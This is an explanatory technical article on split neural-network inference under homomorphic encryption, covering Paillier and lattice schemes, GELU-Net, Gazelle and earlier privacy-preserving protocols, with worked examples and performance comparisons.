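# Split neural-network inference under homomorphic encryption: encrypted linear layers on the server, cleartext activations on the client

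## What the strategy is and the cryptography it rests on

Split inference under homomorphic encryption is a method for getting a prediction from someone else's neural network without showing them the data. The server, which holds the network, does most of the arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the client, which holds the data, does the small remaining part on decrypted numbers.

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) describes a hospital that has trained a network on its patients' retinal images to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and wants to sell predictions to outsiders. If the hospital publishes the network, it has nothing left to sell, and the weights (the numbers fixed by training) may reveal something about the patients whose images were used. If it runs an ordinary web service, users have to upload their images unencrypted, and the hospital becomes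 liable for storing images it may not want. In split inference, the hospital is the server and keeps the weights. The client, say a clinic with one patient's image, keeps the image and the encryption scheme's secret key, which the hospital never receives.

The client encrypts the image and sends it to the server. The server computes the network's first linear layer on the encrypted image and returns the result, still encrypted. The client decrypts it, applies the activation function to the plain numbers, encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer. They repeat this until the last layer, whose output the client decrypts and keeps.

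### Linear layers and activation functions

A linear layer takes a list of numbers a and returns z = Wa + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Each number in z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, has the same form, with many weights repeated or zero. So does average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its mean. The output z is called the pre-activation. An activation function f then acts on it, usually one number at a time. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, while the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result f(z) is the input to the next linear layer.

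Networks alternate the two because linear layers on their own collapse into one. Feed the output of one into another and the algebra gives

W₂(W₁a + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)a + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single linear layer with different weights. A hundred of them in a row could compute nothing that one could not. The activation functions in between prevent the collapse.

Almost all the arithmetic is in the linear layers. Juvekar and colleagues count a million multiplications in a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, while the activation function that follows it has only 1,000 numbers to process. This suits the strategy because linear layers compute weighted sums, the part of the network that the simplest homomorphic encryption can handle.

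### Computing on encrypted data

With ordinary encryption, a ciphertext is of no use to anyone until somebody decrypts it. Homomorphic encryption lets a party without the key do arithmetic on ciphertexts, so that the key holder, on decrypting, finds the result of that arithmetic on the original numbers. Write Enc(x) for an encryption of x. An additively homomorphic scheme offers two operations:

- from Enc(x) and Enc(y), anyone can compute Enc(x + y);
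- from Enc(x) and a known number w, anyone can compute Enc(wx).

A linear layer needs nothing else. The server knows its own weights, so to get the first output, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, it scales Enc(a₁) by w₁ and Enc(a₂) by w₂, adds the two, and adds b. At no point does it multiply one encrypted number by another. (If the weights were encrypted too, it would have to, and an additive scheme would no longer do.)

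The server cannot compute ReLU, because repeating the two operations on Enc(x) yields only functions of the form cx + d. ReLU equals 0 for negative x and x for positive x, so no single choice of c and d works. The sigmoid needs an exponential and a division, which the two operations also cannot provide. Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, needs an exponential for each score and then a division by their sum. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each patch, which the server cannot identify because the numbers are encrypted.

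Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplying two ciphertexts. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) explains that even ReLU and the sigmoid can then be built from additions and multiplications, either exactly or approximately, with a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. Split inference avoids this trade-off by having the client compute these functions.

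### Paillier encryption

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *GELU-Net*, the 2018 system that gave the strategy its name, used an additively homomorphic scheme that Paillier (1999), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, had introduced. The key holder picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product n, along with a base g, for which n + 1 will do. To encrypt a number m smaller than n, one picks a random r and computes

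c = g^m · r^n mod n².

The message is in an exponent, so multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages, and raising a ciphertext to the power w multiplies its message by w. The random r makes two encryptions of the same number look different; without it, the server could encrypt every possible pixel value and compare the results with the client's ciphertexts. To decrypt, the key holder raises c to the power λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. This turns the random factor into 1, and a short division then recovers m.

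In a small example, p = 5 and q = 7, so n = 35, n² = 1225 and g = 36. The client encrypts its inputs 3 and 4, using r = 2 and r = 3, and gets 683 and 1062. The server has a single neuron with weights 2 and 5 and constant 1. It computes 683² · 1062⁵ · 36 mod 1225 and returns the result, 328. The client decrypts this to 27, which is 2·3 + 5·4 + 1. The server has computed the weighted sum without seeing the inputs or the decrypted result. Anyone could factor 35 and decrypt the values, so real keys use an n of several hundred digits. Paillier's scheme works only on whole numbers, so Zhang and colleagues encode a network's fractional values as integers before encrypting them.

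Paillier proved that his encryption scheme hides its messages if and only if no efficient method can distinguish n-th powers modulo n² from other numbers. That problem is at most as hard as factoring n, because anyone who factors n can compute λ and decrypt. Paillier doubted that the two problems are equally hard. The scheme is often said to rest on factoring, but nobody has proved that being able to decrypt implies being able to factor n.

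### The lattice schemes BFV and CKKS

BFV and CKKS, both named after their inventors' initials, hide a message behind a small random error. In simplified form, the secret key is s and a ciphertext is a pair (u, v), where u is random and

v = u·s + Δm + e.

Here Δ is a large scaling factor and e is the error. The key holder subtracts u·s, which leaves Δm + e, then divides by Δ. v looks random to anyone without s. In practice, all these symbols stand for polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and recovering s from many such pairs is the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) problem. Both schemes depend on the difficulty of this problem. BFV computes exactly on integers, while CKKS computes approximately on real numbers. The error in CKKS acts much like rounding error, which suits neural networks well.

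Because a polynomial has many coefficients, one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers in separate slots, a technique called packing. A single addition or multiplication then acts on all the numbers at once. Juvekar and colleagues found that lattice schemes far outperform Paillier in computing time and traffic, even when the task needs only additive operations, as it does here.

The error e is the ciphertext's noise, and it grows with computation. Suppose Δ is 100, the message is 7 and the error is 3. After subtracting u·s, the key holder has 703, divides by 100, rounds, and gets 7. Adding two ciphertexts adds their errors, and multiplying a ciphertext by a weight of 10 multiplies its error by 10. If the error exceeds half of Δ, BFV rounds to the wrong number and decryption fails. In CKKS, the result gradually loses correct digits. Multiplying two ciphertexts together uses up the room for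 error much faster than adding them does. Whoever sets up the scheme must therefore decide beforehand how many multiplications in a row it will support, and supporting more makes every operation slower.

Bootstrapping removes that limit. Craig Gentry introduced it in 2009, in the first plausible construction of fully homomorphic encryption. The server receives an encryption of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure homomorphically. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise, without revealing the message to the server. An early implementation of Gentry's scheme took about 30 minutes for each operation on a bit. Later schemes are faster by many orders of magnitude, but bootstrapping is still slow. Split inference does not need it, because the client already decrypts after every linear layer, and encrypting again produces a ciphertext with fresh,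 small noise. The noise margin therefore only has to cover one linear layer, however deep the network is.

Ring-LWE looks less secure than it did. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that solves some versions of the problem in about n^(log n) steps, where n is now the number of coefficients in each polynomial. For large n, that is far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought necessary. Anthropic reported no improvement for ordinary computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but called the attack impractical. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the current US lattice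 standards. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also sees no threat to deployed systems, though she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

These assurances apply more to the standards than to BFV and CKKS. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use polynomials with 256 to 1,024 coefficients, while the attack has an advantage only at extremely large sizes. That advantage grows with the number of coefficients, and homomorphic encryption typically uses several thousand to tens of thousands, so someone will have to work out separately what resources the attack needs at these sizes. A large quantum computer could break Paillier by factoring n with Shor's algorithm, and CIRG notes that breaking the older systems now in use would take far fewer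 quantum resources than the new attack requires. This matters for a medical image because a server can store today's ciphertexts and decrypt them later if such a computer is built.

### Two secrets and two kinds of opponent

Split inference needs to protect both the client's data and the server's weights, but encryption protects only the data. The server computes on ciphertexts it cannot decrypt, while the client decrypts every layer's pre-activations, each of which is an equation with the server's weights as unknowns. Readers of a claim that such a protocol is "private" therefore need to check whose privacy it protects. Protecting the weights is also separate from protecting the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. Juvekar and colleagues designed Gazelle to hide the weights, but they accept that the client learns the number of layers and the size of each.

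The safety of the secrets depends on whether the other party is semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps all the messages and tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, so protection that works against semi-honest parties can fail completely against it. For example, a malicious client could skip the activation function and send back numbers chosen to expose particular weights, and a malicious server could return something other than the layer's true output to see how the client reacts.

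Both GELU-Net and Gazelle assume semi-honest parties. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is natural, since the participants want correct results and can only get them by following the protocol. The argument is reasonable for their own setting, where several clients train a model together and all gain from a good one. It is weaker for the hospital that sells predictions, because a client that wants the weights loses little if a few of its predictions are wrong.

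### GELU-Net, GELU and split learning

The name GELU-Net stands for "Globally Encrypted, Locally Unencrypted": the data is encrypted everywhere except on its owner's machine. Zhang and colleagues built the system mainly for training, and prediction is the forward half of it. They were reacting to CryptoNets, a 2016 system that ran a whole network under homomorphic encryption by using squaring as its activation function. An obvious worry about their alternative is that a trip to the client for every activation must be slower than staying on the server. They timed it on a desktop computer:

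| How the activation is computed | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Squaring, on encrypted data | 90.6 |
| Fifth-order polynomial, on encrypted data | 1,619.6 |
| Sent to the client (GELU-Net) | 8.9 |

Of the 8.9 milliseconds, communication took 5, encryption and decryption 3.7, and the activation function 0.2. The comparison somewhat favors GELU-Net because it counts one activation at a time, whereas a packed lattice ciphertext lets the server square thousands of numbers in one operation, and because communicating in 5 milliseconds requires a fast connection.

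GELU is also the name of an activation function, the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, which is common in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It is defined as GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero, with a smooth bend in between. For example, GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16. The function is unrelated to GELU-Net, whose training formulas use the sigmoid, but the client has to compute it when the strategy is applied to a transformer that uses it.

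Split learning is another technique with a similar name, and some authors call its prediction phase "split inference". The client runs the first few layers of the network on its own data and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the rest. This adds little overhead, with one exchange per prediction, but neither side encrypts anything, so the server can read the activations, which can reveal a lot about the client's data. Zhang and colleagues show images of handwritten digits that a server reconstructed from a network's activations, although their server also knew the weights of the layers that produced those activations, which a server in split learning may not. Split learning divides the network once, between two layers, whereas GELU-Net's strategy divides every layer between the weighted sum and the activation function, so the client has to take part at each one.

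## One inference, step by step

In *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation*, Barni, Orlandi and Piva (2006) had the client compute activation functions twelve years before GELU-Net. They wanted to prevent the network's owner from learning anything about the user's data and the user from obtaining the network.

### How the early protocols hid the hidden values

*PINFER* (Joye and Petitcolas, 2019) describes the basic loop. The client first sends the input to the server. For each hidden layer, the server sends the client one ciphertext per neuron, and the client sends one per neuron back. The server then sends the final output to the client, so a network with L linear layers needs L round trips.

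This loop exposes every neuron's pre-activation to the client, which only asked for the final output. Barni and colleagues offered two levels of protection, one that covers the weights and a stronger one that also covers the activation functions. Joye and Petitcolas list the measures Barni's group considered. If all the neurons in a layer share an activation function, the client treats every number alike, so the server can send the pre-activations in random order and reorder the returned ciphertexts. To keep the activation function secret, the server approximates it by a polynomial, and the two parties run oblivious polynomial evaluation. This protocol gives the client the polynomial's value at its own number without revealing the polynomial. The server can also add dummy neurons or layers to hide the network's true size from the client.

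The 2006 protocol relied on multi-party computation, a family of general methods that let several parties compute a function of their inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. These methods were slow. Orlandi, Piva and Barni (2007) avoided them in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption*, and also tried to stop users from learning the network's secrets by feeding fake data into an intermediate step.

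In 2008, Piva, Orlandi and colleagues described and implemented such a protocol in *Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification*. To their knowledge, it was the first practical implementation of its kind. Their networks use the sigmoid g, which satisfies g(−a) = 1 − g(a). Before sending the encrypted pre-activation a, the server flips a coin, and on tails it turns Enc(a) into Enc(−a). The client decrypts the value, applies the sigmoid and encrypts the result without knowing whether the sign was changed. If the server changed the sign, it subtracts the client's encrypted result from 1. For example, if a is 2 and the coin shows tails, the client decrypts −2 and returns Enc(0.12), which the server turns into Enc(0.88), the encryption of g(2).

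The coin completely hides the sign of a, and therefore whether the neuron is "on" (output above one half) or "off". The same trick would work for ReLU and GELU, because both satisfy f(a) = a + f(−a) and the server already has Enc(a).

The client still sees the size of a. To obscure it, the server places the network in a larger grid, fills the spare positions with fake neurons, and reshuffles the positions before every run. The fake neurons have random weights, and no real neuron uses their outputs. The client therefore sees many magnitudes without knowing which ones matter. Piva and colleagues concede that each run leaks a little, but argue that the client cannot connect what it learns in one run with what it learns in the next. Their argument is informal, not a proof, and it seems to have a weakness. If a client changes its input only slightly between two runs, each magnitude should also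 change only slightly, which may be enough to follow a neuron through the reshuffle.

Fake neurons use as many resources as real ones. Piva and colleagues tested two small networks on a pair of laptops on a local network, with 1,024-bit keys. One network had 12 hidden neurons and distinguished sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. The other had 20 and ranked applications to nursery schools. With ten times as many hidden neurons as the networks needed, a prediction took 256 kilobytes of traffic for the sonar network and 368 for the nursery one. With 25 times as many, it took 579 and 894 kilobytes. The client also did more work than the server, since encrypting and decrypting took more computation than the server's arithmetic on ciphertexts.

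Xie, Bilenko and colleagues at Microsoft Research, several of whom later built CryptoNets, rejected the approach in *CRYPTO-NETS* (2014). They objected that the back-and-forth causes long delays and burdens the data owner, "effectively making it impractical". It also leaks information about the model, they argued, which is why Orlandi and colleagues had to add safety mechanisms such as a random order of execution. In the Microsoft design, the client sends its encrypted data once, receives the encrypted prediction once and can be offline in between.

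The complaint about leakage is hard to dispute, because sign flips and fake neurons would be pointless if the client saw only the values it needs. The 2008 measurements also support the complaint about the data owner's workload. But Xie and colleagues gave no measurements of the delays, and the case for GELU-Net depends on how those delays compare with the speed of the alternative.

### GELU-Net's forward pass

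Zhang and colleagues arrived at the same loop in 2018 and cite none of these earlier protocols. In their version, the client first generates a Paillier key pair and gives the server the public key. Write a₀ for the client's data, and Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and constants of layer i, which the server holds in the clear. Each layer then takes four steps:

1. The client encrypts every number in aᵢ₋₁ separately and sends the ciphertexts to the server.
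2. The server computes Enc(zᵢ) = Enc(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).
3. The server returns Enc(zᵢ), one ciphertext for each neuron.
4. The client decrypts zᵢ and computes aᵢ = f(zᵢ) exactly, with whatever activation function the network uses.

In the last layer, the client applies softmax instead of f to the decrypted scores and keeps the resulting probabilities. It sends nothing back, so the server never receives the prediction, even in encrypted form. However, the server cannot withhold the raw score of any class from the client, whereas an ordinary prediction service can choose to return only the name of the most likely class.

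Since the server cannot do max pooling, Zhang and colleagues replace it with mean pooling. The client could do max pooling on the decrypted numbers, but the server would then have to send it every number in every patch. When mean pooling directly follows a convolution, the server does both before sending the result to the client. If the patches are 2 by 2, the client then has a quarter as many numbers to decrypt and re-encrypt.

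Step 4 also keeps the numbers from growing. For Paillier's scheme, Joye and Petitcolas encode a fraction x as x·2^P, rounded to an integer, where P is a fixed precision. With P = 8, 0.5 becomes 128 and 0.75 becomes 192. Their product is 24,576, which is 0.375·2^16, so one multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits. The server must therefore scale its constants bᵢ by 2^16 to match the products. If the server computed the following layers itself, the numbers would keep growing until they no longer fit below the modulus n. In GELU-Net, the client can divide out the extra factor of 2^P after decrypting and encrypt again at the original precision, so no ciphertext is multiplied by a weight more than once.

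Zhang and colleagues also train networks in this way, masking the gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights). They protect the weights by limiting how many training rounds in a row one client may take part in, and use neither sign flips nor fake neurons.

### A two-layer example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons with ReLU, and one output. The client's input is (1, 4). The server's hidden layer has

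W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]] and b = (1, 0),

and its output layer has weights (5, 2) and constant −6. In the clear, the hidden pre-activations are

z₁ = 2·1 − 1·4 + 1 = −1,
z₂ = 1·1 + 3·4 + 0 = 13.

ReLU turns (−1, 13) into (0, 13), and the output is 5·0 + 2·13 − 6 = 20.

Now the two parties do the same with Paillier encryption. The client's toy key uses p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77 and n² = 5929, with g = 78. Decryption gives a number from 0 to 76, and the parties agree to read anything above 38 as negative, so 76 means −1.

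The client encrypts 1 and 4, using the random numbers 2 and 3, and sends 5177 and 2539. The server computes

5177² · 2539⁻¹ · 78 mod 5929 = 2918,
5177 · 2539³ mod 5929 = 3475.

The exponents are the weights, and multiplying by 78 adds the constant 1. A weight of −1 requires 2539⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 2539 modulo 5929.

The client decrypts these results to 76 and 13, reads them as −1 and 13, and applies ReLU. It encrypts 0 and 13, this time with the random numbers 4 and 5, and sends 5714 and 4700. For the output layer, the server computes

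5714⁵ · 4700² · 78⁻⁶ mod 5929 = 2374,

and the client decrypts this to 20. With a single output there is no need for softmax.

| Step | What the client sees in the clear | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Client encrypts the input | 1 and 4 | 5177 and 2539 |
| Server computes the hidden layer | Nothing new | Its own weights, and the results 2918 and 3475 |
| Client decrypts and applies ReLU | −1 and 13, then 0 and 13 | Nothing |
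| Client encrypts again | Nothing new | 5714 and 4700 |
| Server computes the output layer | Nothing new | Its own weights, and the result 2374 |
| Client decrypts the output | 20 | Nothing |

The server cannot tell that ReLU set the first neuron to zero. It also cannot tell that ReLU left the second unchanged, because the server sent 13 encrypted as 3475 and received it back encrypted as 4700. The client learns that its input (1, 4) produced −1 at the first neuron, so w₁ + 4w₂ + c = −1, where w₁ and w₂ are that neuron's weights and c is its constant.

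With the sign flips of Piva and colleagues, the server might send Enc(1) in place of Enc(−1). The client would apply ReLU and return Enc(1), and the server would add Enc(−1) to get Enc(0), the correct ReLU output for −1. The client could no longer determine whether the neuron was active, but it could still narrow the pre-activation to 1 or −1.

The ciphertext 2918 also leaks information about the server's weights through its random factor, which is 2²·3⁻¹ modulo 77, or 27. This is the product of the client's own random numbers, 2 and 3, each raised to the corresponding server weight. Anyone who holds a Paillier private key can recover the random factor as well as the message, and Joye and Petitcolas describe decryption in that order, random factor first. The client could therefore use the 27 to rule out many combinations of weights. The server can prevent this with little computation by multiplying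 each result by a fresh encryption of zero before sending it, which changes the random factor but not the message.

### GELU-Net against CryptoNets

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on 2018 desktop machines with 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7 processors and 8 GB of memory, connected by a 1-gigabit-per-second local network. They used a Python Paillier library for GELU-Net and Microsoft's SEAL library for the fully homomorphic encryption in CryptoNets. For a single activation, the round trip to the client took 8.9 milliseconds, about 10 times faster than squaring on encrypted data and 180 times faster than a fifth-order polynomial.

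They compared accuracy on four public datasets: Iris (flower measurements), Diabetes, kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The comparison included CryptoNets and BGN-Net, their name for a 2014 design that approximates the activation function with a polynomial and uses an encryption scheme that allows only one multiplication between ciphertexts. Training with polynomial activations kept failing, so they trained CryptoNets and BGN-Net on unencrypted data and used encryption only for the predictions.

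| Dataset | GELU-Net | CryptoNets | BGN-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| kr-vs-kp | 96.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 96.9% | 91.9% | 90.1% |

GELU-Net's client computes the real activation function, so we hardly need an experiment to show that encryption causes no loss of accuracy beyond rounding. How much accuracy the polynomial systems lose, however, depends on how well they are designed and trained, and the table is probably unfair to CryptoNets on this point.

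Zhang and colleagues timed a single MNIST prediction with each of two convolutional networks. Conv-1 has one convolution and, they say, the same architecture as CryptoNets. LeNet-5, a classic digit recognizer, has two convolutions and more layers after them.

| Network | GELU-Net | CryptoNets |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-1, time | 67.5 s | 1,271.8 s |
| Conv-1, accuracy | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| LeNet-5, time | 85.5 s | 3,009.6 s |
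| LeNet-5, accuracy | 98.9% | 96.7% |

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) reported 99% on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues got 90.9% from what they describe as the same architecture, and only 93.6% even with exact ReLU. Most of the shortfall from 99% therefore seems to come from their training rather than from the squaring.

GELU-Net was about 19 times faster than CryptoNets on Conv-1 and 35 times faster on LeNet-5. These numbers are dated, and CryptoNets was slow for two reasons, one of which is an artifact of the test.

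CryptoNets multiplies ciphertexts by each other whenever it squares a value, which makes every operation slower as networks get deeper. GELU-Net avoids this because its client decrypts at each layer, so going from Conv-1 to LeNet-5 added only 27% to its time, while CryptoNets' time rose to well over double.

Zhang and colleagues timed one image, which distorts the comparison because CryptoNets works on large batches. It packs the pixel at the same position in thousands of images into one ciphertext, so a single pass through the network classifies them all. A client with one image has to wait for the whole pass, with nearly all of the ciphertext slots empty. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues reported about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC, whereas GELU-Net, at 67.5 seconds each, would make 53. GELU-Net was much better for a clinic that wants one answer now, but it would have been about a thousand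 times slower for a hospital with a year's worth of scans to classify overnight.

GELU-Net's own times are just as dated, because it uses Paillier encryption rather than packed lattice ciphertexts. They still allow an estimate of how the 67.5 seconds were spent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), so Conv-1, with five filters moving two pixels at a time, produces at most 980 numbers. At 8.9 milliseconds each, the client's ReLU on them takes under 9 seconds, and the second round of ReLU, after pooling, cannot take longer than the first. Encrypting and sending the pixels adds at most about 7 seconds. If the single-activation timing holds throughout, more than 40 of the 67.5 seconds remain for the server's linear layers.

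## How the server computes linear layers on encrypted data

GELU-Net's server appears to spend most of its time computing weighted sums. Paillier encryption handles one number at a time, and for each weight the server must perform an exponentiation on a number with hundreds of digits. Gazelle, from the same year, uses packed lattice ciphertexts, so one operation acts on thousands of numbers. Unlike split inference, Gazelle also hides the intermediate values from the client, but its methods for linear layers work just as well in split inference.

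### Three operations on packed ciphertexts

Juvekar and colleagues chose the BFV scheme with 2,048 slots per ciphertext. Each slot holds a whole number modulo p, the 20-bit plaintext modulus (about a million), which is large enough for the scaled pixel values and weighted sums of the image networks they tested. The ciphertext consists of numbers modulo q, the 60-bit ciphertext modulus. The scaling factor Δ that separates the message from the noise is about q/p, or 2^40, so decryption works as long as the noise stays below Δ/2, about 550 billion.

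A larger q leaves more room for noise but weakens the encryption unless the polynomials get longer too, and longer polynomials make rotations slower per slot. Juvekar and colleagues kept q below 64 bits so that each number fits in one machine word. They then chose the shortest polynomials that gave 128-bit security, meaning the best known attacks need about 2^128 steps.

The slots are not the coefficients of the message polynomial but its values at 2,048 particular points. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so the server can do either to all slots at once. Juvekar and colleagues timed the three basic operations on a cloud machine with a 2.9 GHz Intel Xeon processor:

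| Operation | Time (microseconds) | Effect on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts slot by slot | 5 | The two noises add up |
| Multiply each slot by its own known number | 10 | Multiplies the noise by a large factor |
| Rotate the slots | 268 | Adds a fixed amount |

Multiplication is fast but can greatly increase the noise. The server builds a polynomial that has the weights as its values, and its coefficients can be as large as p even if every weight is 0 or 1. The noise can therefore grow by a factor of up to p·√2048, about 47 million. The noise limit allows one such multiplication, but two in a row can exceed it by a factor of thousands. To slow the growth, Juvekar and colleagues split the coefficients into 10-bit chunks. The client sends a second ciphertext that holds its input times 2^10, and the server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching chunk and adds the results.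 Each multiplication then increases the noise by a factor of at most about 46,000.

Rotation takes more than fifty times as long as addition. Moving the slots means rearranging the polynomials in the ciphertext, and the result then decrypts only under a rearranged secret key. The client therefore gives the server a rotation key in advance, which lets the server convert the ciphertext back to the original key without being able to decrypt it. To limit the noise from this conversion, the server first cuts the ciphertext into pieces with small coefficients, and the cutting takes 231 of the 268 microseconds. A server that needs many rotations of the same ciphertext can cut it once and then spend only 35 microseconds on each rotation. This shortcut, called hoisting, comes from the cryptographers Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup. (In Gazelle's version of BFV, the slots form two rows of 1,024 that rotate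 side by side. Juvekar and colleagues adapt their layouts to this, and the examples below ignore it.)

Paillier encryption is much slower. Gazelle multiplies 2,048 slots by 2,048 different weights in 10 microseconds, or about 5 nanoseconds per weight, while Paillier needs a separate exponentiation for each weight. A Paillier ciphertext also uses hundreds of bytes for one small number, while Gazelle's 32-kilobyte ciphertext holds 2,048 numbers at 16 bytes each. A single Paillier message can hold several numbers, but Juvekar and colleagues know of no way to rotate them.

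### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

A weighted sum adds numbers from all the slots of the input, but slot-wise operations never combine numbers from different slots, so only rotation can bring them together. The amount of computation a linear layer needs therefore depends mainly on how the server arranges the weights.

Take the matrix

W = [[2, 1, 0, 3], [1, 3, 2, 1], [4, 0, 1, 2], [5, 2, 0, 1]]

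and the encrypted input (1, 2, 3, 4), for which the correct result is (16, 17, 15, 13).

The naive method handles one row at a time. Multiplying the first row by the input, slot by slot, gives (2, 2, 0, 12). The server rotates this by two positions and adds it to the original, which gives (2, 14, 2, 14). It then rotates the result by one position and adds again, so every slot holds 16. Each rotation and addition doubles the number of terms in the sum, so a row of 1,024 weights takes 10 rotations.

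The drawback is that each output ends up in its own ciphertext, so a layer with 128 outputs returns 128 ciphertexts. The server could merge them by multiplying each one by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then rotating and adding. But this second multiplication in a row would increase the noise too much for Gazelle's parameters.

Halevi and Shoup's diagonal method arranges the weights so that the numbers that belong in one sum always land in the same slot. A diagonal starts somewhere in the top row and moves one column to the right with each row, wrapping around at the edge. The server multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the input:

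| Input rotated by | Input slots | Diagonal of W | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 6, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 5 | 2, 6, 8, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 2 | 0, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 12, 1, 0, 0 |
| Sum | | | 16, 17, 15, 13 |

This method takes three rotations, compared with eight for the naive method, and produces the whole result in one ciphertext. All three rotations act on the same input, so the server can use hoisting. However, the noise is larger than in the naive method because the server rotates before it multiplies, and the multiplication also magnifies the noise from the rotations.

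The diagonal method needs almost as many rotations as the layer has inputs, which is wasteful because fully connected layers often have far fewer outputs than inputs. Gazelle's hybrid method instead uses one diagonal per output and wraps each diagonal from the bottom row to the top. If the layer has only the first two rows of W, the diagonals are (2, 3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 1). Multiplying them by the input and by the input rotated by one gives (2, 6, 0, 4) and (2, 6, 12, 1), which add up to (4, 12, 12, 5). Slots 1 and 3 each hold part of the first output, and slots 2 and 4 each hold part of the second. Adding the summed vector to a copy of itself rotated by two gives (16, 17, 16, 17). The hybrid method uses two rotations here, compared with three for the diagonal method and four for the naive method.

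The savings are much greater in larger layers. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, Juvekar and colleagues measured:

| Method | Rotations of the input (hoisted) | Other rotations | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 1,280 | 880 |
| Diagonal | 1,023 | 0 | 192.4 |
| Hybrid | 63 | 4 | 16.2 |

The naive method performs 10 rotations for each of 128 rows, so each rotation takes about 0.69 milliseconds. That is slower than the 0.268 in the earlier table because this test cut each ciphertext into nine pieces instead of three, to keep the noise lower. The diagonal method needs almost as many rotations, but hoisting brings the time for each down to about 0.19 milliseconds, including the multiplication and addition that go with it. (Juvekar and colleagues also list 1,024 output rotations for this case, but the method does not need them and 192.4 milliseconds would be too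 short to perform them.)

The input fills only half of the 2,048 slots, so the client packs two copies of it and the server processes the hybrid method's 128 diagonals two at a time. This requires 64 multiplications and 63 rotations of the input, which take about 12 milliseconds. The result contains 16 partial sums for each output, which the server adds up with four full rotations in about 3 more milliseconds.

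The ranking depends on the layer's shape. With 1,024 inputs and only 16 outputs, the diagonal method still takes 192.4 milliseconds, compared with 110.3 for the naive method and 7.8 for the hybrid. With a single output, the hybrid method does the same work as the naive one, and both take about 8 milliseconds. The server also has to encode its weights as polynomials, which takes 108.5 milliseconds for the 128-output layer under the hybrid method, but it does this only once for all clients.

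### Convolutions

To compute a convolution, the server must combine each pixel with its neighbors. The client packs the image row by row. Rotating by one position brings each pixel's right-hand neighbor into its slot, and rotating by the width of the image brings in the pixel below. For a 3-by-3 filter, the server makes eight rotated copies, multiplies each copy and the original by the matching filter weight, and adds the nine products. All eight rotations act on the same image, so they can be hoisted.

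Rotation brings in the wrong pixels at the edges. In a 3-by-3 image with pixels numbered 1 to 9, rotating by one gives the rows (2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7) and (8, 9, 1). Pixels 3, 6 and 9 have no right-hand neighbors, so the 4, 7 and 1 in the last column are wrong. Juvekar and colleagues remove them by putting zeros among the filter weights. If the weight for the right-hand neighbor is w, the server multiplies each row of the rotated copy by (w, w, 0). This uses no extra slots. The client could instead surround the image with zeros before encrypting it, but a 28-by-28 image with a 5-by-5 filter would then take up 1,024 slots instead of 784, and the server would have to use random numbers to hide the partial sums that appear in the border slots.

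Most convolutions inside a network take many channels, which are images of the same size produced by earlier filters. A 16-by-16 channel fills 256 slots, so eight fit in one ciphertext. Each output channel is the sum of all the input channels after each is convolved with its own filter. The layer is therefore like a matrix-vector product with filters in place of single weights, and the server can group the filters along diagonals as before.

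The server can line up the channels by rotating them either before or after it convolves them. With 128 input and 128 output channels, rotating first was slightly faster for 1-by-1 filters (107 milliseconds against 110), and rotating afterwards was faster for 3-by-3 filters (704 milliseconds against 767).

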